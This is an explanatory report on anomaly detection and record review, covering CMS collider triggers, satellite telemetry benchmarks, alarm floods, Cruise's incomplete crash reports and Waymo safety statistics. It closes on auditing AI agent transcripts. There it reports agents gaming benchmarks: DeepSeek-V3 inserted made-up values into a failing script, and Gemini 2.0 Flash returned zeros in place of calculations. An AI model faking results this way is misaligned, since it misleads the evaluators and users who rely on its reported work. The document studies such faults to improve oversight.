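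An isolation forest cuts the data at random points until every record is separated from the rest, and flags the records that needed the fewest cuts. If five runs made 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 tool calls, one random cut between 1 and 100 isolates the last run 97% of the time. This works when anomalies are few and different from everything else. The method can miss a fault that affects hundreds of runs in the same way, because those runs are hard to separate from each other.

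Clustering software sorts past data into groups of similar records and flags anything that fits none of them. It suits machines with several normal modes, such as a spacecraft that cruises, turns and transmits. But a fault that occurred often enough in the past data without anyone noticing can form its own group and look normal.

Engineers with many similar machines can also compare them with each other at the same moment. If a customer's traffic doubles, all 20 of its servers get busier and none stands out, whereas a comparison with last week would flag all of them. This method can miss a fault that affects every machine at once, such as a bad software update.

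Finally, a person can read runs chosen at random. This needs no definition of "unusual" and can reveal any fault the reader recognises, but it is a very slow way to find rare faults (see the sampling formulas given earlier). A language model can do some of this open-ended reading instead.

### Why no detector is best for every anomaly

Suppose a run can follow any of 1,000 patterns of tool use. Healthy runs follow 100 of these about equally often, and the other 900 together account for one healthy run in 1,000. A detector that flags the 900 rare patterns raises false alarms on 0.1% of healthy runs. If a new fault is equally likely to produce any pattern, this detector has a 90% chance of catching it, and no other rule based on these patterns can raise that chance without more false alarms.

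That is a good argument for flagging rare things, but real faults produce some patterns more often than others. If the use of the borrowed account follows a common pattern (run a command, get an error, run it again), this detector always misses it. A rule that looks for a second account would catch it, but would miss nearly everything else. What counts as rare also depends on what the engineers recorded. If the patterns included the account, the borrowed one would stand out.

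### What a particle collider throws away

Engineers at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, have to make this choice within microseconds and can't reverse it. Two beams of proton bunches circle a 27-kilometre ring, and a detector called CMS surrounds one of the points where they cross. According to *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024), at most 2,544 of the 3,564 time slots per orbit have held colliding bunches, which gives almost 30 million crossings a second. Many descriptions give a rate of 40 million because they also count the empty slots. Each crossing is one event in the data, although it can contain dozens of separate proton collisions.

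Trocino (2025), in *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS*, gives approximate rates for 2025:

| Stage | Events per second | Share of crossings | Size of each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 30 million | all | about 1 MB |
| After the level-1 trigger | 110,000 | 1 in 270 | about 1 MB |
| Stored in full | 7,000 | 1 in 4,300 | about 1 MB |
| Stored in reduced form | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 kB |

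The level-1 trigger runs on programmable chips. It has less than four microseconds per event and uses only coarse data from part of the detector. A large group of computers then examines the events it keeps more carefully, taking about 0.4 seconds for each.

Level 1 normally accepts an event if any of 141 algorithms selects it. Physicists design these algorithms to look for particular signs that a theory or planned measurement calls for, such as a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) above a certain momentum. Ordinary collisions produce many low-energy particles, so the thresholds have to be high to keep the rate of accepted events down. A light new particle that decayed into low-energy particles might never pass. This approach worked for the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted, but Gandrakota (2024) warns in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* that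 it could miss new physics that nobody has predicted.

CMS has two ways to reduce this bias without an anomaly detector. One is scouting, which stores less about each event in order to keep more events. The 30,000 reduced records take up 0.3 gigabytes a second, while the 7,000 full ones take up about 8, so the thresholds can be lower. CMS physicists used scouting data to make the first observation of the eta meson, a particle, decaying into four muons. But scouting keeps only the particles that the trigger software reconstructed and none of the raw data. If physicists later suspect that the reconstruction was wrong, they can't redo it as NASA's ozone team did. The other way, which CMS has been testing since 2024, is to save level 1's coarse data for every crossing, before any trigger selects events.

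Engineers can also collect data with a random trigger. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes such "zero bias" data as events selected with no preference for any physics signature. These events show what ordinary beam crossings look like, but a random sample will usually miss a very rare process.

### How AXOL1TL and CICADA score a collision

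CMS has added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to its level 1 trigger. Both learn from zero-bias data, so nobody has to specify what new physics would look like.

AXOL1TL uses up to 19 objects that level 1 has already reconstructed: ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons, and the missing energy that can indicate an undetected particle. AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each event into eight bell curves instead of eight plain numbers. Training draws the curves' means towards zero, and unusual events tend to have means further from zero. To save time, the original version skips rebuilding the event and uses the sum of the squared means, Σμᵢ², as the score. An event with all eight means at 0.2 scores 0.32, but if two of those means are 3 instead, it scores 18.24.

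Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, went back to the squared reconstruction error. At the same trigger rate, it catches a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth version did.

CICADA works earlier, before level 1 has identified any particles. Its input is an 18 × 14 picture of the energy deposited in the calorimeter, the part of CMS that measures particles' energy. The developers trained an autoencoder on these pictures, then trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's error directly, so only the smaller network has to fit on the chip.

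The most detailed results are in the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). The algorithms take 50 to 80 nanoseconds per event. Operators control the rate of accepted events by setting the minimum score. At the medium threshold, AXOL1TL accepts about 1,500 events a second and CICADA about 620. Events that only these two algorithms select make up less than 1% of level 1's total rate, according to Vami (2026) in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*.

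### What the anomaly triggers have found

In 2024, the two triggers selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other level-1 trigger would have kept. Nearly all of these came from AXOL1TL, because the CICADA data cover less than 2% as many collisions. The CMS Collaboration gives these counts for AXOL1TL:

| Threshold | Events selected | Selected by no other level-1 trigger | Share |
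|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5% |

The higher an event's AXOL1TL anomaly score, the more likely an ordinary trigger has also selected it. This fits a bias that the CMS Collaboration acknowledges, which is that both algorithms favor events with many particles and high energy. Ordinary triggers usually keep such events anyway. Gandrakota describes an arrangement in which CMS fully reconstructs events above the strictest threshold and keeps those above the nominal one as scouting data. The events that only AXOL1TL selects tend to have more modest scores, so their records are probably the least detailed.

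A high score can also have an ordinary explanation. Trocino shows an event from May 2023 that only AXOL1TL selected. It contained 12 jets but also 75 simultaneous collisions, where about 64 were typical, so it may just have been a crowded crossing. A detector fault could look anomalous too. CMS monitors the calorimeter itself with a separate autoencoder because, according to *Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL*, the traditional checks mainly address known problems.

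The triggers could also miss new physics that looks ordinary. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) calls it a fundamental assumption that new physics will be distinct from the background. In the CMS Collaboration's tests, a simulated event with a pair of top quarks had a 98% chance of getting a higher AXOL1TL score than a random crossing. For a hypothetical process that produces many soft, spread-out particles, the chance was only 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) claims that CICADA excels at such soft signals, but CICADA's figure in the same test was 66%. These percentages cover the whole range of scores, though, and don't directly measure performance at the very high scores where the triggers operate.

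The selected events have revealed no new particle so far, but they contain clear peaks from two known ones, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody programmed the software to look for them. The CMS Collaboration says any conclusion about new physics will need a statistical analysis of many events. It also warns that changes in the beam or the detector shift the scores, so the models need regular retraining. ATLAS, another LHC experiment, is starting more cautiously. According to Giacalone, its anomaly trigger, GELATO, accepts one event a second at level 1 and one every ten seconds at the next stage, with targets of 500 and 10 a second.

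Physicists can use slower methods on data they have already stored. Vami describes a search that used five anomaly detectors, each selecting the 1% most unusual events. Physicists then looked for an excess of these events at a particular mass. They found none above three standard deviations, and physicists usually require five to claim a discovery.

The tests behind this search give good evidence for choosing between general and specific detectors. On simulated signals, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than one built for the particular signal. A conventional selection for jets with two cores worked on signals of that type, but did markedly worse than no selection on signals with three cores.

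### Tests on spacecraft telemetry

Simulated signals can test a detector only on what physicists thought to simulate. Spacecraft operators have records of real anomalies, so researchers can check whether a detector would have caught them.

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) reports that fixed limits like those on Deep Space 1 were still the most widely used method. NASA had tried clustering and nearest-neighbour tools on a Space Shuttle mission. These found every anomaly that the engineers had identified but also flagged many normal events.

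Hundman and colleagues instead used a neural network for each channel to predict the channel's next value from earlier values and from the commands sent to the spacecraft. The software smooths the prediction errors and flags those above a threshold. It chooses the threshold so that removing the errors above it would most reduce the mean and spread of the rest, with a penalty for flagging too much. Their data, from a soil-moisture satellite and the Curiosity rover on Mars, became a popular benchmark.

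Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that much of the apparent progress on such benchmarks, including NASA's, might be an illusion. They found that most of the individual examples had at least one of four flaws:

- The anomaly is so obvious that a trivial method finds it.
- Anomalies are unrealistically common.
- Some of the labels are wrong.
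- The anomaly tends to come at the end of the record, so a detector can score well by guessing.

*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) partly disagrees about the last flaw, suggesting that it may be inherent in the problem because machines more often work and then fail than the other way round. That seems fair for a machine that stops for good, but a satellite often recovers and operates for years afterwards.

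The scoring can also be misleading. *PaAno* (2026) criticises "point adjustment", a common practice in which one correct flag anywhere in an anomaly counts as detecting all of it. Suppose a record has 10,000 normal readings and one anomaly of 1,000 readings, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the anomaly, so point adjustment raises its recall (the share of anomalous readings it catches) from 1% to 100% and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) from about 9% to about 91%.

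Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, tried to fix the four flaws. They used years of real telemetry from two missions and had engineers and machine-learning specialists revise the labels several times. They left out a third mission partly because its anomalies were too easy to detect. Besides anomalies, they labelled rare normal events, such as commanded manoeuvres and resets. Less than 2% of the data points fall inside labelled events. The first mission has 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events, and the second has 31 anomalies and 613 rare normal events.

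Their main score is an F0.5, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 1.25*PR*/(0.25*P* + *R*). Recall counts whole events, and the score lowers the precision of detectors that flag long stretches of normal data. Precision has more weight because unnecessary investigations can take up a lot of engineers' time, as *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains. A detector with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 scores 0.79. If the two figures were swapped, it would score 0.48.

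| Detector | Mission 1, six channels | Mission 1, all channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on short windows | under 0.001 | no result | 0.949 | 0.042 |
| Fixed limit of five standard deviations | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.241 |
| Adapted version of Hundman's method | 0.786 | 0.061 | 0.842 | 0.071 |

The isolation forest is the best of these detectors on one small set of channels and useless on the other. On the full set for Mission 2, the fixed limit beats both more complex methods. Anyone who tested on only one set would probably choose the wrong detector for another.

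The 0.949 is also less impressive than it looks, because the score counts catching rare normal events as a success, and the 11 channels contain mostly such events, with large, sudden changes. When Kotowski and colleagues scored anomalies alone, there were nine real ones that no method could accurately distinguish from Mission 2's many rare normal events.

Newer papers use the same benchmark. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) reports results among the best in the agency's public challenge, but its method was built specifically for Mission 1 and might do much worse on another spacecraft. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the method has no labels and learns month by month in chronological order, as it would have to on a new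 mission.

### Nine real alarms among 1,009

Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms if anomalies are rare enough. Suppose a system produces a million events a day, ten of them anomalous. A detector with 90% recall catches nine. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 normal events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

Better recall would hardly help, since catching all ten anomalies would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would reduce the total to 109 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 111,000 normal events.

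The choice of what to score matters just as much. If each of the fleet's 10,000 daily runs contains 100 commands, that makes a million commands a day. A detector with these rates would raise 1,009 alarms a day if it scored every command, but only 19 if it scored every run. Scoring runs would probably lower recall, however, because a single odd command may barely change the score of a long run.

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have published guidance on how many alarms a person can handle. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator, or two every ten minutes, and says that more than 432 a day calls for action. The detector's 1,009 alarms are 3.5 times the target.

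They average seven every ten minutes. If they arrived at random, about 10% of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten, and Emerson's target is under 1%. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", in which alarms come faster than the operator can manage effectively. HPOG, which publishes human-factors guidance for the oil and gas industry, cites a plant at Longford in Australia that had 8,500 alarms during one incident, or 12 a minute. It warns that in an emergency, operators facing even ten a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list.

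These limits are too high for transcripts. An operator can often deal with a plant alarm in minutes, but reading one of the fleet's transcripts takes 35 minutes to six hours, according to the earlier estimates.

But false alarms often have only a few causes. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company cut the average alarm rate by 26% by removing or changing some of its alarms. Spacecraft operators could similarly train a detector to recognise a commanded manoeuvre after it first triggers a false alarm. The detector may then miss a real fault that looks like an event it was trained to ignore. For example, a reset that nobody commanded is an anomaly, but it may look the same as a commanded one.

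CMS can select hundreds of millions of events that may contain nothing new, because physicists analyse them statistically instead of investigating each one. In the fleet, someone has to read every flagged run.

### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose the reviewers can read 100 transcripts a day. If they read only the 100 highest-scoring runs, they will never see a fault that the detector scores as normal. With 100 random runs, they would usually miss a fault that occurs only ten times a day, even one that the detector ranks near the top.

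Reviewers could compromise by reading the 60 highest-scoring runs, 20 from small groups they have reason to worry about, and 20 chosen at random from the whole fleet. The 20 from small groups might include five each from a new software version, a new customer and two unusual types of task. The table gives the chance that each set includes at least one example on a given day, if the first and third faults are spread evenly across the groups.

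| Fault | 60 highest scores | 20 from small groups | 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, eight of them among the 60 highest scores | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten of the 50 runs on a new software version, all with low scores | 0% | 69% | 2% |
| 100 runs across the fleet, all with low scores | 0% | 18% | 18% |

With this split, the reviewers would almost certainly see the first two faults within a week and would have a 94% chance of seeing the third. But if a fault affected only ten low-scoring runs a day across the whole fleet, they would need about 25 days on average to see one of those runs.

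Nobody can calculate the best split without knowing how likely each type of fault is. The 60 should probably fall if the last few top-scored transcripts are nearly always harmless, or if many of them show the same event. In that case, the reviewers could read two or three examples of each event and spend the remaining time elsewhere. The share at CMS is far smaller, with events that only the anomaly triggers select making up under 1% of level 1's rate. But CMS has a long list of predicted physics to study, while the company has much less idea of what its agents will do wrong.

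The random part should never fall to zero, because it is the only fair check on what the detector misses across the whole fleet. If the reviewers find no faults in a month's 600 random runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 50 runs a day, by the rule of three. If they find one, they should look up its score. A low score means the detector lacks a measurement it needs, such as which account ran each command. It also helps if the reviewers don't know why they received a transcript, since they might read a random one less carefully.

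## What do official reports on self-driving cars leave out?

In the earlier cases, the people reading a machine's records mostly worked for the organisation that ran it. Outsiders see much less. In the United States, regulators and researchers who study self-driving cars depend largely on reports the companies write, and these can omit facts that the car recorded and the company's staff discussed.

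### From the car to the public

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff had known and what they had told regulators. Cruise filed the firm's report with a state commission (Cruise, 2024), and it describes in unusual detail how crash data are passed on.

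Within seconds of a collision, a Cruise car produced a computerised recording of its movements for the company's remote assistance centre. A 14-second video was available within minutes. The full data, including a 45-second video from nine cameras, stayed in the car until staff brought the car back to a Cruise building at 1:30 a.m. and began copying the data. Cruise's software finished processing the 45-second video first, by 2:14 a.m., but notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed everything else.

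The company then reduces all this to a form for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has a written narrative and fixed fields, such as the worst injury and whether any airbags opened. NHTSA publishes the forms, but a company can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

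### Why disengagements per mile mislead

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes and disengagements, which are occasions when the test driver or the system ends automated driving. Ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement can be misleading.

Suppose two companies test cars with identical software, and the cars encounter a difficult situation every 100 miles in a city centre and every 1,000 miles in the suburbs. The first company tests in the centre and tells its drivers to take over every time, so it reports one disengagement per 100 miles. The second tests in the suburbs, where its drivers take over in only one difficult situation in ten, so it reports one per 10,000 miles and looks 100 times better. Ranking companies by disengagement rate also rewards them for telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which could make testing more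 dangerous.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company now has to report a test driver's takeover only if it followed a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

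Companies can leave many routine takeovers out of their reports to the DMV, but they have to decide which ones to leave out. Suppose every sensor works, the software misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver takes over. If the company classes this as a precaution, the DMV won't learn of it. Requiring companies to report the total number of takeovers too would be safer, just as it helps to count the readings a filter rejects. If the total rose while reported failures stayed flat, the DMV could ask why.

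The new rules also add data that the old reports lacked. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking, miles travelled, and immobilisations, where a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police have been able since July 1 to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. These notices don't depend on the company noticing or classifying the problem.

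### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. For fully automated systems, it sets two deadlines:

| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing |
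| The 15th of the following month | Damage will probably exceed $1,000, or it is smaller but the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

The order applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without that window, a crash wouldn't count if the system switched off a second before impact. A company must also report crashes it has only heard about, for instance from a news story, before it has verified the facts. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

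The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies also no longer report some minor crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a self-driving car when the damage is under $1,000 and nothing more serious happens. Most of these reports would be of little use, but a run of gentle rear-end collisions might be an early sign that a software update was making cars brake for no reason.

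Companies also no longer file reports for months in which they had no crashes, so a missing report can mean either that there was no crash or that the company failed to report one. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment did little about underreporting.

The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and NHTSA knew of the other two only from social media.

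### What Cruise reported about the dragging

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a crossing and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Cruise says the car had classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over because it had not detected that she was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

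| Time | Account | The movement after impact |
|---|---|---|
| October 2, within minutes | 14-second video | Missing, because the video ends too early |
| October 3, early morning to afternoon | Background statement to reporters | Wrong: it said the car stopped immediately after impact |
| 10:30 a.m. | Video call with NHTSA | Nobody mentioned it, and the video failed |
| 1:40 p.m. | 45-second video sent to NHTSA | Visible in one of the nine camera views |
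| 2:37 p.m. | First written report to NHTSA | Missing |
| October 10 | Second written report | Missing, with a note that there were no updates |
| About 30 days after the crash | Third written report | Included |

Cruise's communications staff drafted the statement to reporters at 12:16 a.m., before they knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer looked at the remote assistance data, worked out that the car had moved one or two car lengths, and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a meeting about the crash at 6 a.m. Senior managers then decided not to correct the statement, and staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. They were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan that had hit the pedestrian first.

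The company planned to play the full video for regulators and answer questions. In the call with NHTSA, the video kept freezing or going blank because of the presenter's home internet connection. At least two people recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody described the dragging aloud, although a company lawyer considered it the biggest issue, according to notes from a preparatory meeting that morning. Staff said they did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials.

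NHTSA's rules required the written reports to cover what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he didn't know the car had dragged the pedestrian. The lawyers who reviewed his first draft had been on the call with NHTSA. They changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

Before filing the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no" and later said he had been referring only to her condition. The paralegal took the reply as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and filed the report. Cruise's procedure required approval only if the paralegal decided that something had changed, so nobody checked his decision that nothing had changed.

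Cruise did not give the DMV a written account of the crash on the agency's collision form. It believed the form applied only to cars with a testing permit, and this car was operating under a permit for commercial service. Cruise instead filed an insurance form, which had no space for a narrative.

### The review and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other causes, but found that the evidence so far didn't establish that anyone had intentionally misled regulators.

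That last finding deserves some caution, because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients and the firm didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Cruise's records showed who had opened the incident database, but not who had looked at the photographs of the scene, some of which showed a trail of blood. A forensic search did not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

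The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. In a settlement with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report its mileage. It also amended four other crash reports to add details.

Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks a three-year agreement. The charge goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from that agency, but it then filed two reports that left the dragging out.

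NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. The longer deadline introduced in 2025 probably wouldn't have produced a complete report, since Cruise's second report was just as incomplete as its first.

### Why RAND asked for 275 million miles

Reports of individual crashes can't show whether self-driving cars are safer than people overall. Even good statistics on deaths take a long time to collect. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than the human rate, which they took to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

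To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r* per mile, a fleet must drive −ln(0.05)/*r* miles without a death, or about 3/*r* by the rule of three. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet can fail this test even if it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were half theirs, it would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Miles driven with old software count only if the new software is no more dangerous.

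Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost RAND's figure, but it doesn't settle the question, because Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries and so don't show whether anyone died. RAND's rate for human drivers also covers all kinds of American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

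### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow useful comparisons sooner. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published another in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers started with the reports companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified.

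| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | about 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes counted | those a person would typically report to police | those with any reported injury |
| Waymo's driverless crashes | 64 | about 183 |
| Difference from human drivers, all cities | −68% | −82% |
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% (small sample) | −84% |

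The two studies agree well on injuries. When IIHS counted injury crashes separately, it found 81% fewer. But the studies count different crashes in different periods, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Such choices can matter a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo's adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

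Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for crashes that aren't reported to the police, which it estimates are 32% of the total. This adjustment is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car swerved and two other cars collided as a result, the crash could appear in NHTSA's data but not in the comparison. Waymo's reason is that police data don't count uninvolved vehicles either. Excluding these crashes makes the two sides comparable, but it also means the comparison can't show whether self-driving cars cause more such crashes.

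Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. Three could partly be good luck, and with average luck the count could plausibly have been as high as about nine, which would still be 85% fewer. The count could also rise, because Waymo includes a case only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

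The overall reduction also hides large differences between types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, and this type now makes up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

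Both comparisons, including the independent analysis by IIHS, rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that it has missed an injury crash, given its sensors and the reporting rules. But the totals can be accurate even when individual reports leave out details. The Cruise collision counts as one crash with a serious injury whether or not the report mentions the dragging. A researcher could calculate Cruise's crash rate correctly without learning that its cars might keep driving with someone underneath.

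Outsiders cannot calculate even the crash rate per mile for Waymo's competitors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but neither company had published how many miles its cars had driven.

### Should companies have to disclose more?

The case for disclosure is probably strongest for mileage. IIHS supports continuous monitoring of driverless cars as they spread, but its president says current data aren't good enough for that. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city, along with a list of the federal report numbers behind its results, so others can repeat the analysis. Mileage reveals very little about how a company's software works, though it does show how fast the company is growing, which it might prefer to hide.

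Companies can reasonably worry that people will misread crash counts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Comparing the full count with police records would make the cars look much more dangerous than they are. Publishing miles driven and crash severity would help prevent that mistake.

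Narratives and safety evidence are harder to disclose because they can contain trade secrets. California asks companies to describe how their evidence supports their safety claims instead of submitting all of it, since the full evidence could be long and highly technical. But Cruise should have described the dragging in its narrative. If NHTSA agrees to withhold part of a narrative, outsiders can't compare that part with a police report or a witness's account.

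Video raises the most serious privacy problem because it can show injured people and bystanders without their consent. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a weaker one for withholding it from a regulator. NHTSA could automatically require the video whenever a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The video should continue until the car's final stop, because a clip of fixed length, such as 14 seconds, could miss the car moving again after an initial stop.

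## What do AI agents' transcripts show that their scores do not?

Researchers who test AI agents usually publish a score that counts successful runs without saying how the agent achieved them. Similarly, a company can report the right number of crashes without mentioning that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. People who have to choose an agent, or judge how dangerous a new model is, often have little besides these scores to go on.

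### From transcript to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking each one. When a run ends, a program called a grader checks the result, for instance by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one or running tests on its code. The grader usually records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the score is the average, so an agent that passes 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%.

A score leaves out almost everything in the transcript. An agent gets the same mark whether it works out an answer, guesses it or copies it from a website. Side effects often don't change the score either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying to answer.

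The score also leaves out cost. On the web-task benchmark Online Mind2Web, testing one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The score can't distinguish the agent's mistakes from faults in the test, either. If an AI company's servers reject an agent's requests because it has sent too many, the agent may stop without reporting the error, and the grader marks the answer wrong.

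Researchers need to read successful runs to find shortcuts and failed runs to find tests that are too strict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a failure mode doesn't threaten the validity of a score if it appears only in runs that failed anyway. This is true of the agent's own mistakes, such as repeating a useless command, because the score already counts the run as a failure. But a faulty test can fail a run that should have passed, which makes the score wrong.

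### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard inspected its logs

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. They then searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, which uses a language model (here GPT-5) to find a specified behaviour.

For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues wrote rubrics, or rules for when to flag a run. The rubrics covered violated instructions, tool errors, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the test environment, and shortcuts. The researchers started with simple questions and refined them, usually until each rubric spelled out a full decision tree.

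Some agents took crude shortcuts. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the researchers' code. When a script kept producing errors, DeepSeek-V3 edited it to insert made-up values. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a grid of zeros instead of calculating the values.

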